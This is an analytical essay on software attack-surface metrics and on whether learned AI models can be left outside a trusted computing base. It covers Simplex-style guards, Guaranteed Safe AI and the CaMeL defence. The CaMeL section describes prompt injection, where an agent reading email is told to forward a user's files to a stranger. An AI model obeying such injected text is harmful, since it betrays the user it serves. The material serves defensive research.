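2. They marked the places where each server changes its privileges or checks who the user is. They assumed that anyone can reach the code that runs before the login check and that only logged-in users can reach the code after it. If a method could run under several combinations of privileges and access rights, they counted it once for each.
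3. They ran both servers as installed and recorded which channels they opened and which files they used.

They could not find a tool that traces data from one method to the next, so they counted only some of the indirect entry points and none of the indirect exit points. The true totals are therefore higher.

For damage, they rated root at 5, a special account called "cyrus" at 4, and an ordinary logged-in user at 3. All of the code in Cyrus runs under the cyrus account, which can read every user's email. For effort, they gave 1 to code that anyone can reach, 3 to code that requires a login, and 4 to code that only administrators can reach. Their counts of entry and exit points then give:

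| Server | Runs as | Who can reach it | Points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root | Anyone | 56 | 5/1 | 280.00 |
| Courier | root | Logged-in users | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | The user | Logged-in users | 142 | 3/3 | 142.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | Anyone, before login | 40 | 4/1 | 160.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | Anonymous users | 35 | 4/1 | 140.00 |
| Cyrus | cyrus | Logged-in users | 35 | 4/3 | 46.67 |
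| Cyrus | cyrus | Administrators | 37 | 4/4 | 37.00 |

These contributions add up to 473.67 for Courier and 383.67 for Cyrus. Manadhata and colleagues report 522.00 and 383.60. The Cyrus figures agree apart from rounding, but the Courier figures don't, even though the paper prints the same contributions for it. Its table may omit some of Courier's points, because it lists 229 and the paper elsewhere gives 239. Counting only the direct points gives 417.67 for Courier and 343.00 for Cyrus. Courier has the larger total in each case.

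The breakdown is more useful to a developer than the total. The 56 points that run as root and are open to anyone make up a quarter of Courier's points but 59% of its total. If Courier's developers could run that code under an account rated at 3, its total would fall by 112 to 361.67, below Cyrus's total. In Cyrus, anonymous access adds 140 to the total.

Manadhata and colleagues saw no clear order among the channels' protocols, so they rated the damage from every channel at 1. Each server has a channel for ordinary connections and one for encrypted connections, both open to anyone, and a local channel with an effort of 4. Courier's channel total is therefore 1 + 1 + 1/4 = 2.25. Cyrus has one more open channel, which lets users edit their mail filters, so its total is 3.25.

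For files, the researchers counted the right to read a file and the right to change it separately, and rated the damage from each at 1. Courier had 74 such rights that required root (effort 5), 13 that required an ordinary login (effort 3) and 53 that anyone had (effort 1), which gives 74/5 + 13/3 + 53 = 72.13. Cyrus had 50 that required root, 26 that required the cyrus account (effort 4) and 50 that anyone had, which gives 50/5 + 26/4 + 50 = 66.50.

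| Server | Methods | Channels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 as reported, 473.67 from the counts | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

Neither server is better in all three respects, so Manadhata and colleagues leave the choice to the buyer. A buyer who mainly fears that an attacker will gain higher privileges on the machine should look at the methods and choose Cyrus, while one who worries about open channels should choose Courier.

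The result for methods depends on how dangerous one thinks the cyrus account is. The researchers rated it below root, which is right if the concern is control of the whole machine. But an attacker who can read everybody's email may already have everything worth stealing from a mail server. Rating the account at 5, the same as root, raises the Cyrus total by a quarter to 479.58, slightly above Courier's 473.67.

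Manadhata and colleagues tested their ratings by varying the gaps between neighbouring levels. Courier kept the larger total in almost every case because it has so many more points. But ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, two file-transfer servers with similar numbers of points, changed places. With gaps of 2 between privilege levels and 17 between access levels, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1. The levels were in the same order both times, so two people could agree on which privileges are more dangerous and still disagree about which server has the larger attack surface.

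Of the three comparisons between the mail servers, only the channel comparison avoids this problem. Cyrus has a channel of every kind that Courier has, plus one more, so its total is larger whatever weights one chooses.

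## Do attack-surface numbers track how secure a system is?

There is decent evidence that vulnerabilities cluster in the code outsiders can reach, but hardly any evidence that a system with a lower attack-surface score is harder to break into. The inventors of the scores warned against relying on the totals.

### The inventors' warnings

Howard and colleagues list several ways to misuse their own metric. Their main objection is to adding up features of different kinds, which they say does not "type check", meaning that it mixes incompatible quantities. With their weights, a system with ten open sockets and no web server filters scores 10, and so does a system with ten filters and no open sockets. The two systems have quite different weaknesses, and without an open socket nobody on the internet could reach the filters. They think it is more meaningful to compare one kind of feature at a time,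 such as the number of services each system runs by default.

A score also applies to only one configuration of a system. If Windows scores lower because it ships with certain features turned off, its owners may turn them back on and be as exposed as before. Howard and colleagues accept that the default still matters if 95% of owners never change it.

They call it "a big mistake" to score Windows and Linux and conclude from the scores that one is more secure. The two systems have different features for attackers to try, and even if the features were identical, the threats would differ.

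Manadhata and Wing acknowledged that the numbers for privileges and access rights in their later method are subjective too. Their definition specifies what to count but not how much weight to give each item.

### What a total hides

Howard and colleagues compared their scores with people's experience of Code Red and Nimda, two worms that spread in 2001, partly through Microsoft's web server. Installing the web server on a Windows NT 4.0 machine nearly doubled its score and put it at far greater risk. Windows 2000 came with the web server turned on. Many people whose machines were infected, including one of the three authors, did not know they were running a web server. Machines that administrators had hardened with Microsoft's checklists escaped Code Red.

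This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Howard's group built its list from features that attackers had already used, and the worms came before the list, so we would expect the metric to fit the attacks of that time.

The totals also put one pair of systems in the wrong order. Hardened NT 4.0 with its web server scored higher than Windows 2000 as installed, yet the hardened NT machines were safe from Code Red and the ordinary Windows 2000 machines were not. Applying the checklists to Windows 2000 stopped the worm but lowered the score only slightly. Code Red needed one particular way in, which made up only a small part of a total that included hundreds of points for other things.

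Heumann, Keller and Türpe, in *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application*, ran into the same difficulty. They rate 22 properties of a website, such as whether it accepts file uploads, and combine the ratings by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The highest possible score is 60.79. They tried it on six sites and applications:

| Site or application | Purpose | Score |
|---|---|---|
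| gaos.org | Information about open-source software | 14.63 |
| A research group's website | Mostly static pages | 16.83 |
| BSCW | Storing and sharing documents | 16.98 |
| cFolders | Storing and sharing documents | 16.98 |
| Livelink | Storing and sharing documents | 21.34 |
| last.fm | Music and social networking | 35.74 |

The research group's mostly static pages score almost the same as BSCW and cFolders, two systems that let many users upload and share files. BSCW and cFolders come from different companies and use different programming languages, but their ratings are identical on all 22 properties. The ratings depend mostly on whether a feature is present, and hardly at all on how large or complex it is.

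The weights are also a problem. The version of Livelink that Heumann and colleagues measured had known faults in how it checked users' input. These faults are an actual weakness, unlike most of the properties the score counts, but fixing them would lower Livelink's score by only 2.5 points, while removing cookies from last.fm would lower last.fm's score by 10.2 points. Heumann and colleagues based the weights on their own estimates of importance and say that future versions should use empirically validated ones. They call the score a "lossy compression" and recommend looking at the individual ratings for detailed comparisons.

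### Comparisons with reported vulnerabilities

A more direct test is whether systems with higher scores have more vulnerabilities. Mussa (2016), in *Quantifying the Security Risk of Discovering and Exploiting Software Vulnerabilities*, describes an early attempt by Manadhata and others, who compared the file-transfer servers ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. Wu-FTPD had the larger total for entry and exit points and more reported vulnerabilities.

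But these are the same two servers that swapped order when Manadhata and colleagues varied their ratings, so different ratings could have led to the opposite prediction. The other two parts of the measurement didn't support the prediction either, since the servers tied on channels and ProFTPD had the larger total for data. Even without these problems, one correct prediction would be weak evidence, because a coin toss would pick the right server half the time.

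In their 2011 paper on the metric, Manadhata and Wing reported three exploratory studies. They analysed Microsoft's security bulletins, surveyed Linux system administrators, and examined security patches for open-source programs. The bulletins and the survey mainly support the choice of inputs to the metric. The patches test more directly whether it tracks security, because developers write them to make a program safer, and one can check whether they also lower the program's measured attack surface. But many patches cannot lower it. For example, a patch that adds a missing length check, as for the Windows flaw of 2002, leaves every entry point in place.

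Mussa designed a better-controlled comparison using two releases of the Apache web server. The releases do the same job and face similar attackers, which is much closer to the conditions Howard and colleagues had in mind. Mussa compared the total for entry and exit points with vulnerability density, the number of known vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code.

Vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per line of code, is poorly suited to testing an attack-surface metric. Suppose a new release has twice as many lines, entry points and vulnerabilities as the old one. Its attack surface has doubled and its users face twice as many flaws, but its density is unchanged. The metric would look wrong even though it correctly indicated the greater danger. Two releases also provide only one comparison, so even perfect agreement would be weak evidence.

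The result of any such test also depends on which vulnerabilities are included. Mussa groups buffer errors, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, with the vulnerability types that may be less closely related to the attack surface. But the 2002 Windows flaw, which attackers could reach by two routes, was a buffer error.

### Crashes as a map of reachable code

The best evidence concerns where vulnerabilities are within one system, rather than how systems compare. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) used crash records from Windows 8. When a program crashes, Windows can save a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and which called which. If a user's actions led to the crash, users can reach all the code on the trace, and an attacker may be able to reach it too. The traces also include code deep inside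 the system, which Manadhata and colleagues had mostly been unable to trace from the entry points.

The researchers used crashes in users' applications, crashes in the Windows kernel, and crashes that Microsoft's testers had caused by fuzzing (feeding a program random or malformed input). They left out crashes due to faulty hardware. They counted a program file (binary) as part of the attack surface if it appeared on at least one trace. These files made up 48.4% of the binaries and contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. On average, a binary on the approximated surface had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities as one off it.

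The difference is large, but reachability may not explain all of it. A crash is itself a sign of faulty code. Testers also use fuzzing to find vulnerabilities, so they may have found some of the flaws through the same crashes that put the binaries on the list. The 48.4% is a share of binaries, not lines of code. If the binaries that crash are bigger than average, reading only those would save much less than half the work, as with the size-based model that Shin and colleagues tried on Firefox.

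Theisen and colleagues also tested whether the map would improve a statistical model for predicting which code is vulnerable. They trained it on everything, then on the approximated attack surface alone:

| | All code | Attack surface only |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable binaries that the model found | 7% | 10% |
| Flagged binaries that were vulnerable | 50% | 50% |
| Vulnerable source files that the model found | 2% | 5% |
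| Flagged source files that were vulnerable | 50% | 69% |

The map helped, but the model still missed at least nine in ten of the vulnerable binaries and files. Knowing which code outsiders can reach narrows the search but doesn't show which of that code is faulty.

The map was much narrower for Firefox, where only 8.4% of files appeared on a trace, according to Theisen's *Reusing Stack Traces*. The summary also gives a figure of 72.1%. The wording is ambiguous, but this is presumably the share of files with known vulnerabilities that appeared on a trace. If so, the method works better on files than on whole binaries, which makes sense because a binary can contain a lot of code that never runs.

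Crash records are no use for comparing products. The approximated attack surface grows whenever a crash occurs somewhere new, so a popular or unstable program tends to have a larger one than a program with few users. Approximating the surface this way also requires a lot of data. The Windows study used ten million traces, and a preliminary Firefox study used one million.

Theisen acknowledged that nobody had yet established how well the approximation matches the real attack surface. Theisen proposed checking this by starting from every function that accepts outside input and following all the calls from there, but knew of little research that had defined the attack surface this way for actual software.

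### One phrase, 48 definitions

Part of the reason is that people mean different things by "attack surface". *Attack Surface Definitions* (Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues, 2018) collected 644 works that used the phrase. Of these, 459 (71%) neither defined it nor cited a definition. Excluding another 51 that were irrelevant to the review raises the share to 77%.

The remaining works included 48 that gave a definition of their own. Other authors had cited 19 of these, which the reviewers sorted into six groups. The groups have different consequences for a developer who fixes a program's last vulnerability but leaves all its features in place:

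| Group | The attack surface consists of | After the last fix |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Code, channels and data that a system exposes | Unchanged |
| Adversaries | All the ways an attacker could do damage | Smaller |
| Flows | Paths that data and control can take | Unchanged |
| Features | A list of things to attack, such as open ports | Unchanged |
| Barriers | Defences, such as firewalls | Unchanged |
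| Reachable vulnerabilities | Flaws that users can reach | Gone |

A new firewall can shrink or grow the attack surface, depending on the definition. It blocks some of the paths that data can take, so the surface shrinks if it consists of flows, but grows if it consists of barriers. Two companies that both report halving their attack surface may therefore have done very different things.

Theisen and colleagues recommend choosing a definition that suits the system and citing it. They regard Howard and colleagues' definition as canonical, but do not think it fits every case. Of the 644 works they reviewed, 55% discussed attack surfaces only in theory, and just 41 applied the idea to particular binaries, files or functions.

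### Lower counts, same risk

Even with a fixed definition, a developer can lower the count without making a system safer. Howard and colleagues note that their score treats all sockets alike, although a socket that carries several complex protocols is more exposed than one that carries a single protocol. Putting ten services behind one socket would therefore take nine points off the score, but attackers could still reach all ten, and the new code that sorts incoming messages might have flaws.

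Removing code does not always help either. Software debloating removes code that a program's users do not need, and researchers often measure its benefit by counting gadgets. A gadget is a short run of the program's own instructions that ends with a jump to an address an attacker may be able to control. An attacker who has corrupted the program's memory can chain gadgets together to make the program do something new without adding code, so fewer gadgets should give the attacker less to work with.

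Brown and Pande (2019) showed in *Is Less Really More?* that this count can mislead. In some of their tests, debloating removed a large share of a program's gadgets but left an attacker just as able to build an attack, because an attacker needs only one usable gadget of each necessary kind. Suppose a program has 50 gadgets that can call the operating system to run a command, and debloating has an independent 90% chance of removing each one. On average the count falls by 90%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 survives is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

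Debloating can also create gadgets, because changing a program changes the sequences of instructions in it. Brown and Pande found cases where debloating reduced the number of gadgets but the new ones were more useful to an attacker than the old ones. They proposed measuring what an attacker can do with the gadgets that remain.

*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2024) tested ten tools on 20 programs. Only 13% of the attempts produced a program that still worked soundly and robustly, and the tools typically did not improve security significantly.

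### Can anyone measure security?

Steven Bellovin argued in 2006 that software is too brittle for any security metric to be meaningful, since a single bug can completely defeat an otherwise strong defence. On this view, removing 90% of a system's entry points may not make it any safer if one of the remaining entry points has such a bug.

Vilhelm Verendel's 2009 survey, *Quantified security is a weak hypothesis*, examined how research published between 1981 and 2008 had supported the hypothesis that numbers can represent security. Verendel found that researchers had seldom tested their methods against data from real systems, so it was unclear whether most of the methods were valid. Heumann and colleagues cite the survey and agree that quantifying security meaningfully is still an open problem.

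Cormac Herley argued in 2016 that nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Refuting the claim that every secure system has a small attack surface, for example, would require showing that a system with a large attack surface is secure.

Real data can also mislead because people respond to warnings. Mussa compared two systems for rating how exploitable a vulnerability is with records of which vulnerabilities had known exploits. Both systems gave high ratings to many vulnerabilities that had no known exploit. But after also comparing the ratings with the rewards that software companies pay for vulnerability reports, Mussa concluded that developers may have fixed the worst vulnerabilities first. If so, the ratings looked wrong partly because people had acted on them.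 An attack-surface score could look wrong for the same reason, since a team that learns its product is badly exposed is likely to review it more carefully.

The usual reply is that one can compare two systems without measuring the security of either. Howard and colleagues advise counting what is countable and using the numbers only for relative comparisons. They point out that security analysts are more willing to rank threats than to give absolute figures, and that ranking does not require estimating the probability of an attack. Heumann and colleagues claim that if two systems are otherwise equal and face equal populations of attackers, the one with the smaller attack surface should on average be less vulnerable.

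This reply answers Herley's objection, because data could refute the claim. The claim would have been false if Windows NT machines without a web server had caught worms as often as otherwise identical machines with one. The reply also partly answers Bellovin's objection. By the set-inclusion argument, removing an entry point and changing nothing else cannot give attackers a new way in, wherever the fatal bug is.

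But the conditions exclude most of the comparisons that buyers want to make. Rival products differ in code quality as well as exposure, and the better-written one may have more entry points. The metric is informative mainly when a developer compares two versions of one program in the same environment, looks at one kind of feature at a time, and checks that the code behind a missing feature has not become reachable by another route.

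Howard and colleagues give the example of a developer deciding when a server should open several hundred sockets. The server can open them all when the machine starts, which is simpler and makes it respond faster, or open each one only when a logged-in user asks for it. By counting the sockets, the developer can see how much more of the server the first option exposes to people who haven't logged in, and weigh that against the speed.

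## Can a learned model be left outside the trusted base?

A learned model can be left outside the TCB for any property that something simpler can measure and enforce. The model gets its behaviour from training, so engineers can't review it line by line as they would a kernel. But they can sometimes build a system so that a property holds whatever the model does, just as a program that encrypts its files keeps them secret whatever the disk driver does. The model is then outside the TCB for that property. But something else has to enter the TCB in its place, and for many of the harms people fear from AI, that replacement is very large.

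### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers were using this approach before modern AI. Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* presents a design, called Simplex, for machines whose best control software is too complex to verify. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way of combining two controllers so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The simple controller defines a safety envelope, the set of conditions from which it can still keep the machine safe. The complex controller is unrestricted inside the envelope, but the simple one takes over if the machine is about to leave it. Lecture slides with the same title as Sha's paper give the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

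Suppose a learned model flies a drone that must not cross a certain line. The drone is heading straight for the line at 20 metres per second. The simple controller can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so the drone needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A guard checks the drone ten times a second, and between two checks the model might speed the drone up at the same rate. The drone would then cover another 2 metres and reach 20.5 metres per second, from which it needs 42 metres to stop. The guard must therefore take over if a check finds the drone less than about 44 metres from the line.

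This calculation works even if the model is badly trained or is trying to cross the line. But the guard does need several things:

- It must know the drone's position and speed, from sensors that the model can't interfere with.
- It must know the most that the model could do before the next check.
- It needs a fallback that works from everywhere inside the envelope.
- It must have the final say over the motors.

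These needs resemble Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, which must check every access and resist tampering. The guard's sensors, brakes and physics are all in the TCB. If its position estimate could be wrong by 10 metres, it has to take over at 54 metres instead of 44. The model is still in the TCB for getting the drone to its destination, because the drone won't arrive if the model keeps flying it at the line.

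### What the guard has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply this pattern to AI in general. They want guards that let engineers vouch for a whole system while assuming little or nothing about its AI components. Testing alone can't provide enough confidence for the most critical systems. Aircraft makers must keep catastrophic failures below about one per billion hours of flight, and showing this just by running the system would take around 115,000 years.

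Their example of a good case is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Conventional navigation software can locate it, and conventional guidance can bring it back. A self-driving car is much harder to guard, because the guard has to locate other cars and pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. The guard's braking rule may be simple and proved correct, but it is only as reliable as its information about the road.

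In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and unknown, so the software never determined her path. A braking rule that relied on the same software for her path would have had no path to check, even if the rule had been proved correct.

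Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements, of which these five show the main differences:

| Guard | How it perceives the world | Can engineers vouch for the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional backup | Conventional software | Yes |
| Check on the AI's actions | The AI's own picture | No |
| Check on the AI's actions | A separate picture from a second AI | No |
| Check on the AI's actions | One picture built by two different AIs | Weakly |
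| The previous check plus a conventional backup | Both | Yes |

A second AI system helps less than one might expect because the two systems' failures, like those of Amber's seven keys, may not be independent. A scene that confuses one system may well confuse the other, and nobody can feasibly test how often that happens.

Only the conventional backups give strong assurance, and they are crude. A simple radar with emergency braking may brake needlessly, and it misses some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. They therefore suggest using the second AI to make emergencies rarer, so that people can tolerate a crude backup. Nuclear plants similarly have a limitation system that acts before the shutdown system is needed. Sometimes it is better to change the task,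 for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians in traffic.

A guard for a language model often has to interpret text. No conventional sensor can detect that an answer is misleading or biased, so the guard may need a learned model, which then becomes part of the TCB. The exceptions are outputs that ordinary software can check, such as schedules, designs and program code. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a design if the design passes a trustworthy check.

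### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend such checks to much more general AI systems. Their proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof that the system, or its output, meets the specification according to the world model. If it can't, it may instead provide a bound on the probability of a violation.

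One example is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxins. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a set limit, so the AI system itself can remain a black box.

The verifier can be very small because, like Lean's kernel, it only has to check proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues say this takes "just a few hundred lines of human-written code". The world model can't be as small, because it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. If it leaves out a way in which a sequence can cause disease, the verifier will approve a dangerous sequence even though it checked the proof correctly. So the world model is probably most of the TCB in a design like this, and counting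 only the verifier's lines would miss it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, and using one would put a learned model back into the TCB. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank above those.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a highly accurate and understandable model of human behaviour, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI system. They suggest instead specifying a range of things that people might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This assumes much less about people but makes safety harder to prove. For example, a car that has to be safe whatever a pedestrian does can hardly drive past one at normal speed.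 Narrowing the range makes the car more useful but brings back an assumption about what pedestrians will do.

The proof can also account for uncertainty in the world model. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound falls to about 37% after a million steps, which take less than 12 days at one step per second. Someone also has to justify the value of ε. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving systems for limited periods, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup ready, much as in Simplex.

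They have two answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is right, and a good reason not to penalise an approach for having a long list of assumptions. The other is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But humans might be unable to audit the model that guides an AI system's plans, so this doesn't show that they could trust it.

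### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of the risk.

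He also thinks the necessary models are far out of reach. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, with two billion atoms. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the data to start such a simulation would be another huge task. Scientists at Google had taken years to map about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data.

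One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a much stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Their early goals include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating bodies. Steve Omohundro, who had argued for provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, argued similarly in the comments on Dickson's post. He proposed having a regulator or committee cryptographically sign safe sequences, and building synthesisers that provably refuse anything unsigned.

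That seems much more achievable, but the proof would no longer show that the sequences are harmless. The TCB would now include the people who sign them, the signing keys, and the machine's tamper sensors. A buyer also still couldn't easily tell whether the machine in front of her is the one the proof describes, which was Dickson's last objection.

Omohundro also gave the example of bridges, which engineers build confidently by following established rules. An AI system could design a bridge and supply a proof in Lean that it follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI. Another commenter answered that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule but still falls down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering rules would probably fail against powerful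 adversaries, and said this was why people need proofs that cover everything an adversary of a given kind could do. But those proofs would depend on a model of the bridge that stays accurate under the same kind of search, which the rules don't provide.

A third commenter drew a distinction that explains much of the disagreement. Proving that a program can withstand attacks is realistic, because the proof is about the program. Proving that the program will never harm anything else is far harder, because the proof would need to describe every system the program could affect. For example, the program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database.

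Developments since 2024 fit this distinction. Omohundro reported that experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving. AI has since written the proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and of the 123 software libraries. But the library proofs concern programs running on models of a processor and of Linux, both of which people designed to follow written rules. They make a guard's code much easier to verify but do little to show that the guard's model of a street or a patient is accurate. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker broadly supports using AI to write verified software but says that it is no substitute for work on AI safety.

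### Could human values stay out of the specification?

Another way to shrink what people must trust is to prove more of the system. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay by an engineer who builds verified systems, gives the example of a lightbulb controlled over the internet. The engineer's project proved the program, the compiler and the processor correct as a single unit. The specifications between these layers, such as the definition of the programming language, can be far longer than the specification of the lightbulb.

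A mistake in one of these can normally ruin a proof. Suppose a program reads the 101st item of a list that has only 100. The programmer may assume that this returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's specification allows anything at all to happen. Each layer can be correct by its own definition, and the whole system can still fail. But if engineers prove all the layers together, the mismatch makes the combined proof fail. If that proof succeeds, any mistakes that remain in the middle specifications can't affect the final theorem. People then have to trust only the specification at the top, which describes what the lightbulb should do, and the one at the bottom, which describes the hardware that everything runs on. (They also have to trust the proof checker.)

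In 2026 the same writer applied this idea to human values. The writer argues that complicated specifications are the biggest risk in formal verification, and that human values would make a very complicated one because evolution did not favour values that are easy to write down in code. Parts of a specification also interact, so a proof for one with 100 separate concerns may have to deal with 4,950 pairs. The writer hopes to treat humans as verified systems treat a complicated programming language. An AI system could build detailed models of people internally, and a proof would show that these models serve some simpler goal, so nobody would have to trust the models themselves.

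Engineers can prove what a compiler does from a description of the processor beneath it, but no similar description exists from which to prove a model of human beings. This weakens the comparison, because such a model comes from observation and can be wrong, so it would join the assumptions at the bottom of the proof, as part of the world model. The writer suggests that verified AI scientists might make up for this, but even a scientist who reasons perfectly depends on data. The lightbulb essay acknowledges the related problem that existing proofs assume perfect knowledge of the layer below, while AI agents will have to deal with uncertainty and perhaps with hostile platforms.

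Leaving people out of the top-level goal also has a drawback, because a system can then meet the goal without doing what people want. The same engineer's verified garage-door opener is meant to open only for the holder of a certain private key. That specification is short and contains no theory of human beings. But the owner wants a door that opens only for her, and a door that opens for a thief who has stolen her key still meets the specification. Somebody has to trust that the key stays with its owner. A simple goal for a powerful AI system would need a similar assumption to connect it to what people want, and a capable optimizer is the kind of system that would find the cases where that assumption fails.

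### CaMeL and hostile text

For language models that use tools, designers have already built a guard that needs no theory of human values. An AI agent that reads its user's email may come across a message containing instructions, such as to forward all her files to a stranger, and follow them as if she had written them. This attack is called prompt injection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to limit what it can achieve without relying on the model to resist it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

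1. A "privileged" language model receives the user's request, but not the emails or web pages, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, such as a name or a date, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" language model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
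4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Even if a hostile email completely misleads the quarantined model, it can't add a step to the plan. It can only change a value, which is labeled as coming from an untrusted source. The quarantined model is therefore outside the TCB for the property that untrusted text can't make the agent take a forbidden action. This protection is more precise than a sandbox, which limits what a whole program can do. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an agent that a sandbox allows to send email can still leak secrets in a plausible-looking message.

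The protection makes the agent less useful. In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the agent plans to find Bob's address in a channel's messages and send him a note about a meeting. Their policy forbids sending messages to an address from an untrusted source, so it blocks the plan even if all the messages are honest. They also ran CaMeL, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, on 97 office, banking, travel and chat tasks. It completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user had asked, which a stronger model would probably improve, and most of the rest failed because a policy blocked them. The tasks contained no attacks, so these figures measure lost usefulness, not how well the protection works.

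CaMeL doesn't ensure that the values are true. If a hostile web page gives a false price, the quarantined model may return it and the user may believe it. CaMeL also checks each tool call separately, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole plan, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every security ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole plan before it runs. They tested it on seven plans they had written, each of which broke one rule, usually a rule about the whole plan. The extension caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because of how they had chosen the rules.

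The TCB still includes the interpreter, the policies and the labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticises the use of Python for the plans, because features such as error handling make it hard to guarantee where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

The privileged model is in the TCB too. CaMeL keeps hostile text away from it, but assumes it will try to do what the user asked. In the extension, anything this model writes directly into the plan counts as trusted, so it could send money to a stranger by writing in the stranger's account number. The rules about who may read a value might stop it from leaking some private data, but they wouldn't stop the payment.

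## Do alignment methods meet the conditions that make these metrics informative?

Mostly not, if the method works by training a model or by inspecting one. Counting lines of code or entry points tells people something useful about security under six conditions:

- An enforced boundary separates the parts that people trust from the rest.
- The systems under comparison do the same job and face the same threat.
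- The units, such as lines of code, carry roughly similar risk.
- Somebody can complete the list of trusted things.
- That list stays the same as the system changes.
- The system doesn't react to measurement.

Ordinary software meets these conditions only approximately, and the metrics are still of some use. Their usefulness for alignment therefore depends on how far alignment methods fall short.

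Training methods change a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others, often according to people's ratings. Inspection methods look for bad behaviour by testing the model, reading the reasoning it writes as it works, or analysing the numbers it computes internally.

### No fences inside a neural network

A neural network computes its output through many layers of arithmetic, using billions of numbers, called weights, set by training. In the usual design for language models, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers that every later layer can read. The network has no equivalent of a processor's user mode, so nothing stops one part from using or disturbing another part's results. If only the model's training prevents it from helping someone build a weapon, every weight is in the TCB for that property.

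Coral, a character in Yudkowsky's sequel to his 2017 dialogue, insists that everything exposed to an attacker must be robust, along with everything those parts interact with. This rule fits a system with no internal boundaries, such as a neural network, but it is too strong for some operating systems. Qubes, for example, runs programs in separate virtual machines, and to a first approximation only the software that keeps the machines apart has to be correct.

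A system can be modular without its parts being isolated from each other. Linux drivers are modules, for example, but any of them can overwrite the kernel. Some critics of the security comparison argue that networks are fairly modular because researchers can often swap parts without breaking the model, but this does not show that the parts are isolated. Researchers who study a network's internals might find the part that represents some dangerous knowledge, but finding it does not isolate it from the rest of the network, and the next round of training can change all the weights at once.

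Some boundaries exist outside the model. They include guards like those in Simplex and CaMeL, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists others, such as sandboxes and reviews of proposed code changes. It makes sense to ask how much code and how many people such a boundary depends on, so TCB size can help compare ways of containing a model, but it is little help in comparing ways of training one.

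### Different jobs and different threats

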